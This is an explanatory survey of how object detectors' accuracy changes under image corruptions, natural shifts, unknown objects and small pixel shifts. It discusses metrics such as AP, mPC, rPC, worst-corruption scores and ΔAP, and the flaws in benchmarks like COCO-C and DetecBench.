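# Sensitivity of Neural Object Detectors to Out-of-Distribution Inputs and the Measurement of Residual Vulnerabilities

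## What a detector outputs and what it means for an image to be out of distribution

An object detector is a program that finds objects in an image and names them. Given a photograph of a street, it returns a list of rectangles, each with a label such as "car" or "person" and a confidence score between 0 and 1 for that label. Current detectors are neural networks trained on thousands of images on which people have drawn and labelled the correct rectangles, usually for a fixed list of classes. The standard public collection is COCO (Common Objects in Context), a set of everyday photographs with 80 classes of object.

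Driving systems, robots and harvesting machines rely on detectors, and the images a detector receives in use differ from its training images. They may contain fog, blur from camera shake, or a kind of object that no annotator labelled. Researchers call such images *out of distribution*. A sensitivity study changes the input in a known way and measures the effect on the output.

### From image to boxes

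Most detectors process an image in three stages. A *backbone*, a stack of filtering layers that designers usually take from an image classifier, turns the pixels into grids of numbers called feature maps. A *neck* combines maps of different resolutions to provide both the fine detail needed for a distant car and the wider context useful for a near one. A *head* then predicts boxes and class scores from the combined maps. YOLO26, a current real-time detector from the company Ultralytics, predicts at three scales, which the architecture overview *YOLO26* (2026) assigns to small, medium and large objects.

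A detector starts with far more candidate boxes than there are cars in the image. *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) gives figures for two older designs on a 640 by 480 pixel image. Faster R-CNN, which first picks out promising regions and then classifies them, passes on 1,000 candidates. RetinaNet, which classifies every candidate directly, starts with 163,206. A regressor adjusts the edges of each candidate box, and a classifier scores it for every class and for "background". The detector then discards candidates that don't score high enough for any class.

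Several of the remaining boxes usually surround the same car. Non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates by going through the boxes of each class from the highest score down and deleting any that overlaps heavily with a higher-scoring one. YOLO26 can skip this step. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes two alternative heads on one shared backbone and neck. The default head learns to give a single box per object and outputs at most 300 boxes. The other produces 8,400 candidates, needs suppression, and is typically a little more accurate. Some deployment software lacks an operation that the default head requires and automatically uses the other head instead. The same trained network can therefore return different boxes on two devices, so anyone reporting a sensitivity measurement should state which head they used.

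Finally, the system discards every box whose score is below the *confidence threshold*. With a threshold of 0.5, a slight change in the image can remove a car's box from the output by lowering its score from 0.51 to 0.49, even though the numbers inside the network have hardly changed.

### Scoring the boxes: IoU, precision, recall and AP

Evaluators decide whether a predicted box is correct by measuring its *intersection over union* (IoU) with the box an annotator drew. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for no overlap. A box of the right size that sits a fifth of its width too far to the left has an IoU of 0.8/1.2, or 0.67. If it is off by a third of its width, the IoU falls to 0.5, the usual minimum for a correct box.

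A detection with the right class and enough overlap is a *true positive*. Any other detection is a *false positive*, and an annotated object that no detection matches is a *false negative*. Each object can match only one detection, so a second good box on the same car is a false positive. When two boxes are eligible, *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) matches the object to the one with the greater overlap, while *One Metric to Measure them All* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2020) matches it to the one with the higher score.

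*Precision* is the share of detections that are correct. *Recall* is the share of objects that the detector found. Lowering the confidence threshold can only keep recall the same or raise it, and it often costs precision, so one pair of values says little. *Average precision* (AP) summarises all the pairs. Suppose the detector returns four boxes for the three cars:

| Box | Score | Outcome | Precision so far | Recall so far |
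|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | correct | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 0.7 | correct | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | false | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/3 |
| 4 | 0.3 | correct | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/3 |

AP is the area under the precision-recall curve. Each correct box adds a strip one third wide, and the strips have heights 1, 1 and 0.75, so AP = (1 + 1 + 0.75)/3 = 0.917. Box 3 adds no strip, but it lowers the precision at which the detector finds the third car from 1 to 0.75.

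Evaluation software approximates this area by sampling the curve at fixed recall levels. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) explains that the precision used at each level is the highest at that recall or beyond. For the three cars, the PASCAL VOC 2007 challenge, which uses 11 levels, gives 0.909, and COCO, which uses 101, gives 0.916.

*Mean average precision* (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. COCO also averages over ten IoU requirements, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The box with an IoU of 0.67 would pass four of them. Papers often call this COCO average "AP", and many multiply it by 100. On that scale, the five sizes of YOLO26 score between 40.9 and 57.5. Tests on degraded images use the same metric and report it as mean performance under corruption (mPC). Dividing mPC by the score on clean images gives relative performance under corruption (rPC).

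AP can't help in choosing a confidence threshold, because discarding low-scoring boxes never raises it. In the street example, a threshold of 0.4 removes box 4 and lowers AP to 2/3. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025), a study of unknown objects, describes the usual choice as the threshold that maximises mAP on ordinary test images, but taken literally, keeping every box would always satisfy that rule. The threshold has to be chosen on other grounds, such as how serious a missed car is compared with a false alarm, which AP doesn't measure.

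### Why detection is harder to assess than classification

An image classifier gives one answer per image, which is either right or wrong, whereas a detector gives a list of labeled boxes whose length isn't known in advance. The detector can miss an object, mislabel it, misplace its box, or report an object that isn't there. Comparing its output before and after a change in the image requires first matching the boxes in one list to those in the other.

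Bolya and colleagues sort these errors into six types by overlap and class. A box of the right class with an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 is a localisation error, and a well-placed box of the wrong class is a classification error. The other types are boxes with both errors, duplicates, boxes on background, and missed objects. One mistake can count twice, because a misplaced box on a car is a false positive and, if no better box exists, the car is also a false negative. The sorting needs no confidence scores, so it is useful for general vision-language models that return boxes without them. *Evaluating Large Vision-language Models for Surgical Tool Detection* (2026) uses it in place of ordinary mAP, which does not apply without those scores.

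The visible fault also does not reliably indicate its cause. Miller and colleagues traced each missed object to the stage of the detector that caused the miss. Either no candidate box was on the object, the regressor moved a good box away from it, the classifier labelled it as background or as another class, or suppression deleted a well-placed box in favour of a worse one with a higher score. The study counts this last case as a classifier fault because the scores caused it. On COCO, classifier faults accounted for 77.5% of Faster R-CNN's misses and 94% of RetinaNet's. They also caused most of the misses that looked like localisation errors.

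### Three kinds of departure from the training data

The easiest out-of-distribution image to produce is a degraded image of known objects. A tester takes an annotated photograph and applies a *corruption*, such as blur, noise or artificial fog, at a graded *severity*, usually from 1 to 5. The objects stay in roughly the same place, so the original annotations still apply. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus et al., 2019) found that Faster R-CNN fails on objects that a person can still see clearly through added snow.

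Natural shifts arise without applying a filter, for example from a different camera, an unusual viewpoint, or the use of a drawing in place of a photograph. Researchers can't set their severity, and several things change at once. Miller and colleagues tested detectors trained on COCO on household objects that a person rotated in front of a humanoid robot. Faster R-CNN missed 37.5% of these objects, compared with 28.8% of the objects in COCO's validation images. RetinaNet missed 48.5% and 32.7%, respectively. On a collection of low-light photographs, both detectors missed about the same share of objects as on COCO. These rates are only roughly comparable because the collections contain different classes, but they suggest that an image can look unusual to a person without making a detector miss many more objects.

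An *unknown object* belongs to a class the detector was not trained to name. *FindMeIfYouCan* distinguishes two outcomes, in which the detector either gives the object a known label with a score above the threshold or ignores it. Training rewards ignoring the object, since everything outside the list of classes counts as background. Whether ignoring it is acceptable depends on the use. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a system whose training classes did not include dogs.

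An image can depart from the training distribution in more than one way at once. Michaelis and colleagues open with a picture of a dragon, which Faster R-CNN labels as a bird. When snow covers the scene, the detector misses the dragon altogether. COCO has no dragon class, so the first picture already shows an unknown object with a known label, although the paper presents the example as a failure under snow.

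Much of the literature distinguishes *covariate shift* from *semantic shift*. Covariate shift means that the images change while the right answer for each image stays the same, and it covers both corruptions and natural shifts. Semantic shift usually means new classes. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as independent axes, with driving at night as an example of covariate shift and a first encounter with a bicycle as an example of semantic shift. But usage is not settled. Ferreira and colleagues call new classes "novelty" and use "semantic shift" for known objects in an unfamiliar form, such as an overturned truck.

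### Out of distribution relative to a training set

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines test data as out of distribution when the joint distribution of images and labels differs from that of the training data. The term therefore only has meaning relative to a particular training set. Miller and colleagues also tested images from robots exploring underground, which look nothing like the images in COCO. Both detectors missed only about 17% of the objects, the lowest rate in the study. They had been trained on about 28,000 images that the robot team had collected, so the underground test images resembled their training data.

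Whether a shift is covariate or semantic also depends on the reference set. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) points out that snow and beaches are background in many collections but are classes in ImageNet-21K, a large set of labelled images. A photograph with unexpected snow would be a covariate shift for one model and a semantic shift for another.

To check whether an image is out of distribution for a detector trained on COCO, one can inspect the COCO training images. The classification dataset usually used to pretrain the backbone also counts as training data. This check is much harder with web-scale data. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) compared ImageNet-C, a standard test of classifiers on images corrupted by blur, noise and other effects, with LAION-400M, a vast collection of web images. Searching LAION-400M for the names of the corruptions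 turned up similar images. A model trained on such data may therefore score well on blur only because it saw many blurred images in training.

Li and colleagues built six stranger distortions, including mosaics of small pictures and bent vertical lines, and argued that these lie further from web data. A statistical distance between image features was about 70 for their set and about 40 for ImageNet-C. They also treated the lower accuracy of existing models as evidence of distance, but this evidence is weaker because a distortion can also lower accuracy by destroying information in the image. All of this concerns classifiers, but the difficulty applies to any detector trained on the same kind of data.

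*Open-vocabulary detectors* look for whatever classes a text prompt names. They have no closed list of classes, so "unknown object" is just as hard to define for them. In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) propose drawing the boundary separately for each model. A concept counts as recognised if the match score between image and phrase exceeds a cutoff, which they set for each model so that about 5% of unrelated images would exceed it for any phrase. Across 37 vision-language models, recognition on the harder part of their benchmark ranged from 0.5% to 59.6%. These models matched whole images with phrases and drew no boxes, so the figures do not transfer to detectors. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) tested detectors on road images with generated objects inserted. Open-vocabulary detectors did much better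 than Faster R-CNN but still missed objects in plain view, and their results varied between prompts that meant nearly the same thing.

### Sensitivity, robustness and residual vulnerability

*Sensitivity* is how much a detector's output changes for a stated change in its input, whether or not the output is correct. Suppose the detector gives no box to a fourth car half hidden behind a van, and still gives it none when fog is added at each severity from 1 to 5. The output for that car is perfectly stable, even though the detector never found it. A change in output can also be an improvement. If a little fog removes the false box 3 from the earlier example and leaves the other scores alone, AP rises from 0.917 to 1.

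*Robustness* means keeping acceptable performance over a stated range of input changes. The claim "mAP stays above 40 on COCO images at fog severities 1 to 3" can be checked because it specifies both the range and the acceptable level, which "robust to bad weather" leaves open. Sensitivity measurements can support a claim of robustness, provided the detector was good enough on the unchanged images. Some authors, including Li and colleagues, reserve the word for good performance on a corruption that was absent from training, so a report of robustness should state whether the training images included the corruption.

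Detectors also need to be tested separately on ordinary images. Ferreira and colleagues stress that out-of-distribution data are not always dangerous and in-distribution data are not always safe. Even on ordinary COCO images, Faster R-CNN missed 28.8% of objects. No test can cover every possible change, so Michaelis and colleagues use a varied sample of corruptions and instruct others not to train on them.

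A *residual vulnerability* is a failure that testers can still find or bound after engineers have trained or modified a detector to resist it. Suppose engineers retrain the street detector on foggy images and its average loss in fog nearly disappears. The detector may still miss distant cars at severity 5, or in patchy fog, unlike the even fog it trained on. Testers can search for such cases, and each one they find proves that a weakness remains. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, because it depends on where the testers looked and for how long. For some kinds of change, testers can also calculate a limit on how much the output can change.

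## Measuring accuracy loss under graded image corruptions

Synthetic corruptions suit sensitivity measurements because other laboratories can repeat them. The usual method for detectors comes from Michaelis and colleagues, who adapted ImageNet-C, the corruption test for image classifiers, in 2019. They rewrote its code to accept photographs of any size, in color or black and white, and added rules for scoring detectors on the corrupted images.

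### The COCO-C protocol

The protocol uses 15 corruptions in four groups:

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic transform, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Shot noise imitates the random arrival of light at a camera sensor, and impulse noise replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. An elastic transform stretches and squeezes small regions of the picture.

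Each of the 15 corruptions has five severities. Testers apply every corruption at every severity to every test image, which produces 75 degraded copies of the dataset, and score the detector separately on each copy. For the 5,000 COCO validation images, this produces the 375,000 images of COCO-C. The same procedure produces Pascal-C from the PASCAL VOC 2007 test images and Cityscapes-C from Cityscapes street scenes.

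The protocol reserves all 15 test corruptions for the final score and bans training on them. It provides four others for tuning (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and colour saturation). Earlier work had found that classifiers trained on some distortions still perform poorly on new ones.

Write P for the detector's score on clean images and P with subscripts c and s for its score under corruption c at severity s. In these terms, mPC and rPC are

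$$\text{mPC} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5}P_{c,s}$$

and

$$\text{rPC} = \frac{\text{mPC}}{P_{\text{clean}}}$$

For COCO-C and Cityscapes-C, P is AP averaged over the usual COCO IoU thresholds. For Pascal-C, it is AP at a single IoU threshold of 0.5. The benchmark ranks detectors by mPC, but developers are asked to report all three numbers.

### What mPC and rPC reward

The 2019 results on COCO-C are now mainly of historical interest, since the larger sizes of YOLO26 beat nearly all of these detectors on clean images. They still show how the two measures behave:

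| Detector | Backbone | Clean AP | mPC | Points lost | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 | 50.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101-64x4d | 41.3 | 23.4 | 17.9 | 56.6% |
| Cascade R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 40.4 | 20.1 | 20.3 | 49.7% |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | ResNeXt-101-64x4d | 50.6 | 32.7 | 17.9 | 64.7% |

Replacing the backbone of Faster R-CNN with a larger one raises its rPC by more than six percentage points, although both versions lose about 18 points of AP under corruption. This is because rPC equals 1 − d/P, where d is the number of points lost and P is the clean score, so rPC rises with P even when d stays the same. With the same 18-point loss, Hybrid Task Cascade would have an rPC of about 64%, almost exactly its reported value.

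Michaelis and colleagues present rPC as the measure that separates better generalisation from higher clean performance, but it does so only if corruption removes a fixed share of the clean score. This roughly holds for Cascade R-CNN, which improves on Faster R-CNN through its head and scores higher on clean images but keeps the same proportion of its score under corruption, about half. When the improvement comes from a larger backbone, the loss is closer to a fixed number of points, so rPC indicates a gain in robustness that subtracting mPC from the clean score does not show. Readers can calculate both measures from the clean score and mPC.

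A worse detector can also have a higher rPC. One Faster R-CNN, trained only on photographs restyled as paintings, had an rPC of 65.6%, compared with 50.2% for the ordinary version. But it scored just 21.5 on clean images and 14.1 on corrupted ones, and the ordinary version beat it on both. mPC correctly ranks the ordinary version higher, but a detector can raise its mPC purely by being better on clean images. *On the Robustness of Object Detection Models on Aerial Images* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2023) therefore warns that a higher mPC does not by itself mean greater robustness, and treats rPC as the better guide. That overcorrects, because for someone choosing a detector to use in fog, its accuracy in fog matters more than the share of its clean-image accuracy that it keeps.

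Averaging also hides how accuracy declines as severity increases. Suppose one detector scores 30, 28, 20, 8 and 4 as fog thickens from severity 1 to 5, and another scores 22, 20, 18, 16 and 14. Both average 18, but the first is better in light fog and nearly useless in thick fog, so a claim that it is robust might hold for severities 1 to 3 but not across all five. mPC also weights every corruption equally, however often it occurs in practice, so snow counts for one fifteenth of a detector's score even if the detector is used on a harvesting machine that only works in summer.

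rPC also depends on the dataset. Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, trained separately for each collection, had an rPC of 60.4% on Pascal-C, 50.2% on COCO-C and 33.4% on Cityscapes-C. The Pascal-C figure is higher partly because its metric accepts looser boxes. Scoring does not explain the drop from COCO-C to Cityscapes-C, since both use the same metric and the clean scores are almost equal (36.3 and 36.4). Michaelis and colleagues attribute this drop to the many small objects in the street scenes. An rPC measured on everyday photographs can therefore greatly overstate how robust a detector would be in a driving system.

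### DetecBench and the worst-corruption score

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) is the largest corruption study of detectors so far. Its detection part, DetecBench, covers 61 detectors in 4,087 evaluations, including both corruption tests and bounded worst-case tests. The detectors range from Faster R-CNN to MM Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector from January 2024. To limit computation, the study ran all corruptions at severity 3 only.

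DetecBench adds the 3D Common Corruptions to the 15 corruptions from COCO-C. The 2D corruptions treat a photograph as flat, whereas the 3D ones use a depth map, which gives the distance of each point from the camera. Fog can then hide a distant car while leaving a near one visible, and a moving camera can blur near objects more than far ones. Ordinary photographs, such as those in COCO, have no depth measurements, so the 3D corruptions use estimated depth. The eight 3D corruptions in the score are fog, blur from a camera moving across the scene ("xy") or into it ("z"), focus set too near or too far, low light, sensor noise and reduced colour depth. The score excludes two video-compression corruptions because running them on two of the detectors would have taken too much computation.

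The main measure is the worst-corruption score, which the study calls GAM, for "generalization ability measure". It is the lowest mAP that a detector obtains on any of the 23 corruptions:

$$\text{GAM}_3 = \min_{c} P_{c,3}$$

All the detectors had very low scores, including those with the best clean accuracy, because the score keeps only the worst result across corruptions. The detectors kept reasonable accuracy on most corruptions, though well below their clean level, but they failed almost completely on 3D fog and the two 3D motion blurs.

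*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* justifies including these corruptions on the ground that they are very realistic. If so, they expose a serious weakness that COCO-C misses. But when every detector fails on the same image, the image may contain too little information, and errors in the estimated depth may have added damage that real fog would not cause. Asking people to find the objects in the same images would help separate these explanations.

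An invented example with four corruptions shows how the mean and the minimum can disagree:

| Detector | Noise | Snow | JPEG | 3D motion blur | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 24 | 32 | 1 | 21.25 | 1 |
| B | 20 | 18 | 24 | 2 | 16 | 2 |
| C | 18 | 16 | 20 | 10 | 16 | 10 |

A ranks first by the mean, with B and C indistinguishable. C ranks first by the minimum, which is reasonable because it is the only detector that still works under motion blur. B also ranks above A by the minimum, but this is misleading because B leads by only one point under motion blur, where both have failed, and A leads by six to eight points everywhere else. Without motion blur, the minima for A, B and C are 24, 18 and 16, and the ranking reverses.

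The minimum mAP across corruptions suits a claim that has to hold under every listed condition, such as "mAP stays above 15 on all of these corruptions". It is poor for ranking detectors when all their minimums are near zero. It also depends heavily on the list, because adding a corruption can lower the minimum but never raise it. Each score is still an average over 5,000 images, so the minimum can hide worse results on individual images.

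DetecBench reports a strong correlation between clean mAP and the worst-corruption score, and says that its findings stay the same with the mean score instead. The result for the mean is more informative, because the worst-corruption scores are very low and mostly come from two kinds of blur and one kind of fog. The study also found that detectors with a high mean on the 2D corruptions tend to have a high mean on the 3D ones, and it recommends running only the less demanding 2D set to compare detectors. This works for ranking detectors, but the 2D results would have been badly misleading for predicting how much accuracy a detector will lose in depth-aware fog.

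### Severity 3 is a different amount of damage in each corruption

Taking a minimum over corruptions "at severity 3" makes sense only if severity 3 means something similar for each corruption. The number is only an index into a list of program settings, such as blur width or JPEG quality. In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of these settings by comparing COCO images before and after each corruption at each severity.

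They used three measures of image difference. PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) depends on the average squared change in pixel values and falls as the change grows. At 20 decibels, a typical pixel has moved by a tenth of the full brightness range. SSIM (structural similarity) compares local patterns of light and dark. LPIPS passes both images through a trained neural network and compares the features it extracts, so a higher value means a greater difference. The LPIPS values for five of the corruptions show how loosely severity and damage are connected:

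| Corruption | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.329 | 0.419 | 0.513 | 0.595 | 0.664 |
| Fog | 0.206 | 0.255 | 0.311 | 0.340 | 0.404 |
| JPEG compression | 0.215 | 0.258 | 0.286 | 0.354 | 0.416 |
| Colour saturation | 0.112 | 0.187 | 0.083 | 0.256 | 0.337 |
| Elastic transform | 0.424 | 0.511 | 0.207 | 0.332 | 0.404 |

By this measure, the mildest Gaussian noise changes an image more than fog at severity 3 does. Some severity scales are also out of order. The elastic transform is strongest at severity 2 and weakest at severity 3, so a study run only at severity 3 would test it at its weakest. Other scales have uneven steps. Snow darkens or brightens far more of the picture at severity 2 than at severity 1, lowering PSNR by 4 decibels, but its effect hardly changes between severities 2 and 3.

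These measures disagree too much for any one of them to redefine severity so that equal numbers mean equal damage. At severity 3, PSNR is 12.3 decibels for fog and 15.8 for Gaussian noise, which makes fog the stronger corruption, but by LPIPS it is much weaker. A large change in pixels also doesn't reliably hurt a detector. Michaelis and colleagues plotted the rPC of Faster R-CNN on each Pascal-C corruption against the size of the pixel change and found a weak correlation of 0.45 in the unexpected direction, with accuracy tending to fall less under corruptions that changed the pixels more. Fog and brightness shift nearly every pixel but leave edges and shapes in place, while impulse noise alters few pixels and does great harm. SSIM gave a correlation of 0.48 in the expected direction. With only 15 corruptions, correlations of this size could easily be due to chance, so it is safest to conclude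 that neither measure predicts the accuracy loss well.

Becker and colleagues accordingly leave the existing severities alone and publish the measured strengths beside them. Their software can also match corruptions by measured strength. A tester chooses a target on one of the scales, and the program picks the severity that comes closest. This helps most when two programs produce the same kind of damage. The study measured two versions of Gaussian blur, one from the ImageNet-C family and one from research on image quality, where severities follow what people can see:

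| Severity | ImageNet-C version: PSNR | LPIPS | Image-quality version: PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5 | 0.171 | no change | 0.000 |
| 2 | 24.3 | 0.316 | 35.6 | 0.026 |
| 3 | 22.9 | 0.402 | 27.4 | 0.161 |
| 4 | 21.9 | 0.462 | 24.2 | 0.300 |
| 5 | 20.8 | 0.544 | 21.3 | 0.491 |

Severity 3 in the image-quality version is about as strong as severity 1 in the other version, and severity 4 is about as strong as severity 2. Two laboratories using different versions could therefore test the same detector with "Gaussian blur at severity 3" and truthfully report very different results.

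In the table above, severity 2 of one version and severity 4 of the other nearly agree in PSNR and LPIPS, but their published SSIM differences are 0.009 and 0.202. The study probably calculated SSIM with different settings for the two families. Some of the image-quality programs also seem to have malfunctioned. According to PSNR, five of the 24 left the images unchanged at every severity. JPEG compression scored below 5 decibels, an error of more than half the brightness range, which would make most photographs unrecognisable.

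These faults could help explain one of the paper's findings. The ImageNet-C corruptions generally reduce the accuracy of YOLOv10-m, a mid-sized real-time detector, more than image-quality distortions of the same nominal severity do. Becker and colleagues attribute the difference to the purposes of the two families, since the designers of ImageNet-C wanted to stress models. That is plausible, and the two blurs support it, but a family would also look milder if some of its programs left the image unchanged.

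The elastic transform has a separate problem, which is that it moves parts of the image but leaves the annotated boxes in place. If a detector correctly locates a displaced car, its predicted box overlaps less with the annotated one, and under COCO's stricter overlap thresholds a small displacement is enough to make a correct detection count as a false positive. Part of the measured accuracy loss is therefore an error in the test. Leaving the elastic transform out of the average, or moving the boxes along with the pixels, would remove this error.

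### Choosing corruptions by where they arise

The four corruption groups in COCO-C are a convenience, and the average within a group can be misleading. The "weather" group includes brightness, which has as much to do with exposure as with weather. If a detector becomes more accurate only on brightened images, its weather average rises even though it is no more accurate in snow or fog.

Becker and colleagues classify each corruption by the stage at which it arises (in the environment, in the lens and sensor, in the software that processes or compresses the image, or in the transfer of data through the system) and by its visible effect, such as noise, blur or a change of colour. Combining the two gives 12 groups. The word "causal" in the paper's title refers only to the stage of origin, not to statistical inference about causes. The researchers acknowledge that assigning a mixed case to one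 group is a matter of convention.

The two-way scheme separates corruptions that look alike, such as blur from a badly focused lens, from movement during the exposure, and from software that smooths away noise. Each varies with different settings and leaves a different pattern in the image, so good results on artificial Gaussian blur don't guarantee good results on the others. The scheme also puts the four corruptions in COCO-C's "digital" group into four separate groups (contrast, geometry, resolution and compression).

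None of the 15 corruptions in COCO-C arises in data transfer or covers part of the lens. Becker and colleagues fill these gaps with 16 simulated camera and system faults, including an obstructed lens, a damaged sensor and memory errors. Their benchmark, COCO-Degradation, combines these faults with 19 corruptions of the ImageNet-C kind and the 24 image-quality distortions. The hardware faults produced abrupt failures in YOLOv10-m that the conventional corruptions had not shown. Some of these faults are poorly suited to graded severity. A "broken sensor" changes the image by the same 19 decibels at all five levels, so its severity number carries almost no information.

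Some corruptions have no natural severity levels. He et al. tested detectors on aerial photographs partly covered by cloud, a condition that COCO-C lacks because clouds rarely come between a person's camera and its subject. They cut clouds out of 30 satellite scenes and pasted them onto clear aerial images. Because the clouds differ in shape as well as thickness, the images could not easily be sorted into five levels, and the study reports a single score for cloud.

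### Several benchmarks called COCO-C

The name COCO-C is ambiguous. Becker and colleagues list several datasets called COCO-C or built as variants of it. The original applies every corruption at every severity to every image. Another version applies one corruption at one severity to each image, cycling through the list. A third keeps the name but replaces the corruptions with camera faults. Others damage selected parts of the image or apply corruptions in pairs.

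The version that applies one combination of corruption and severity to each image, in rotation, needs 5,000 images instead of 375,000. But it measures something slightly different, even for the same detector and corruptions, because AP over a mixed set of images isn't the average of the separate APs. Suppose a clear image and a foggy image each contain two cars. In the clear image, the detector finds both, with scores of 0.9 and 0.8, so AP is 1. In the foggy image, it reports a false box at 0.6, finds one car at 0.4 and misses the other, so AP is 0.25. The mean is 0.625. If an evaluator pools the images, the false box ranks below both cars from the clear image, and AP becomes (1 + 1 + 0.75)/4, or 0.69. With pooling, confident detections on easy images reduce the effect of errors on hard ones. Spreading 5,000 images over 75 combinations also leaves only about 67 for each, which is very few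 for a dataset with 80 classes.

The number of corruptions averaged can also vary. DOTA-C, the general corruption benchmark for aerial images by He and colleagues, averages over all 19 corruptions, including the four that the original protocol reserved for tuning. If a detector averages 18 on the first 15 corruptions and 26 on the other four, including those four raises the same detector's mPC from 18 to 19.7. DOTA-C also scores at an overlap of 0.5, which is a second reason its figures are unsuited to comparison with those from COCO-C.

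To make corruption scores repeatable, Becker and colleagues recommend reporting the program that produced the corruptions, its severity settings, how images were assigned to conditions, and the measured strength of the damage. When corruptions are applied in sequence, the report should also give their order, because blurring a noisy image produces a different picture from adding noise to a blurred one.

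These differences limit what recent results can add to the 2019 table. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) tested YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLO11 and the transformer-based RT-DETR on a version of COCO with mixed corruptions. Each image kept the same type of corruption while the severity rose from 1 to 5. Their mAP still fell steadily as severity increased. The study also tested YOLOv10-m on each corruption separately, and the size of the fall varied widely between corruptions. Newer detectors are therefore still sensitive to corruption, but it is hard to tell whether they are less sensitive than those Michaelis and colleagues measured, because a pooled score on mixed images is not comparable to an mPC from the original protocol.

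## Measuring the effect of small shifts and changed surroundings

Corruptions remove or distort information in an image. A detector's output can also change when the image stays clear, for instance when the whole image shifts by one pixel or when an unchanged object appears against a different background.

### Shift equivariance and how downsampling breaks it

Suppose every pixel of a street photograph moves one place to the right. An ideal detector would return the same boxes with the same labels and scores, each one pixel further right. The name for this property is *shift equivariance*, which *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2021) defines as

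$$f(g(I)) = g(f(I))$$

where I is the image, g is the shift and f is the network. Shifting the image and then running the detector should give the same result as running the detector and then shifting its boxes. A classifier needs *invariance* instead, since its label should not change at all.

A convolutional network slides the same small filters across the whole image, so each filtering step simply passes a shift on, except near the edges. The trouble comes from downsampling, as Chaman and Dokmanić (2020) explain in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*. To save computation, the network repeatedly shrinks its feature maps, often by keeping every second value. A row of eight values with one bright spot shows the effect:

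| Position of the spot | Row before downsampling | Values kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 0 9 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 9 0 0 |
| One place right | 0 0 0 9 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| Two places right | 0 0 0 0 9 0 0 0 | 0 0 9 0 |

If a layer halves a feature map by keeping every second value, shifting a one-value spot by two places moves the output by one, but shifting it by one place can make it vanish. Real networks filter the map before discarding values, so a feature usually changes in strength instead of disappearing. Blurring the map first reduces the problem without removing it. After three halvings, only shifts by multiples of eight pixels are certain to move the output without otherwise changing it. *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection* (Manfredi and Wang, 2020) notes that RetinaNet's most detailed output map is eight times smaller than the image in each direction. A small change in a feature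 can push a car's score below the confidence threshold, or change which of two overlapping boxes survives suppression.

Like downsampling, padding can make a network sensitive to shifts. Networks usually pad the image border with zeros, and a network can use this padding to work out where in the frame an object lies. Vision transformers cut an image into square patches and combine information across them. *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Soselia et al., 2023) attributes their sensitivity to shifts to the cutting into patches, the codes that mark each patch's position, and, in some variants, combining information from only some of the patches.

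### The ΔAP measure

Manfredi and Wang wanted a single number for how much a detector's accuracy can vary under small shifts. They placed each test image at several offsets on a slightly larger black canvas, so that no part of an object left the frame. They followed a protocol that Azulay and Weiss (2018) used for classifiers in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* With a maximum shift of one pixel, each image has four versions: unshifted, one pixel right, one pixel down, and both.

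The next step is to choose one version of every image so that AP over the whole dataset is as high as possible, and then to choose again so that it is as low as possible. The measure is the difference:

$$\Delta\text{AP} = \text{AP}_{\text{best}} - \text{AP}_{\text{worst}}$$

The best version of one image depends on the versions chosen for the others, because AP ranks the detections from all images in a single list. An exhaustive search would therefore have to compute AP for every combination. With four versions of each of COCO's 5,000 validation images, there are 4^5000 combinations.

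Manfredi and Wang use a greedy search instead. It starts with every image unshifted, then takes one image at a time, tries all four versions of it while holding the other images fixed, and keeps the version that gives the highest AP. One pass takes 20,000 AP computations, and further passes changed the result by less than 1%. A second search keeps the version that gives the lowest AP. The detector obtains both resulting scores on actual sets of shifted images, so the greedy search can understate the full range of AP but never overstate it.

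The search uses AP50, which is AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The results for a maximum shift of one pixel are now history, but no less instructive:

| Detector | Unshifted AP50 | Worst | Best | ΔAP50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 56.7 | 53.9 | 59.0 | 5.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 59.0 | 55.7 | 62.1 | 6.4 |
| CenterNet | 53.0 | 49.2 | 57.3 | 8.1 |

CenterNet predicts objects as points on a map, without preset candidate boxes. It was the least stable of the three detectors, even though its training included randomly cropped images. Manfredi and Wang take this as confirmation that such training is not enough to make a detector stable. The comparison is weak evidence for this, because CenterNet also differed from the others in its backbone and in how it removes duplicate boxes.

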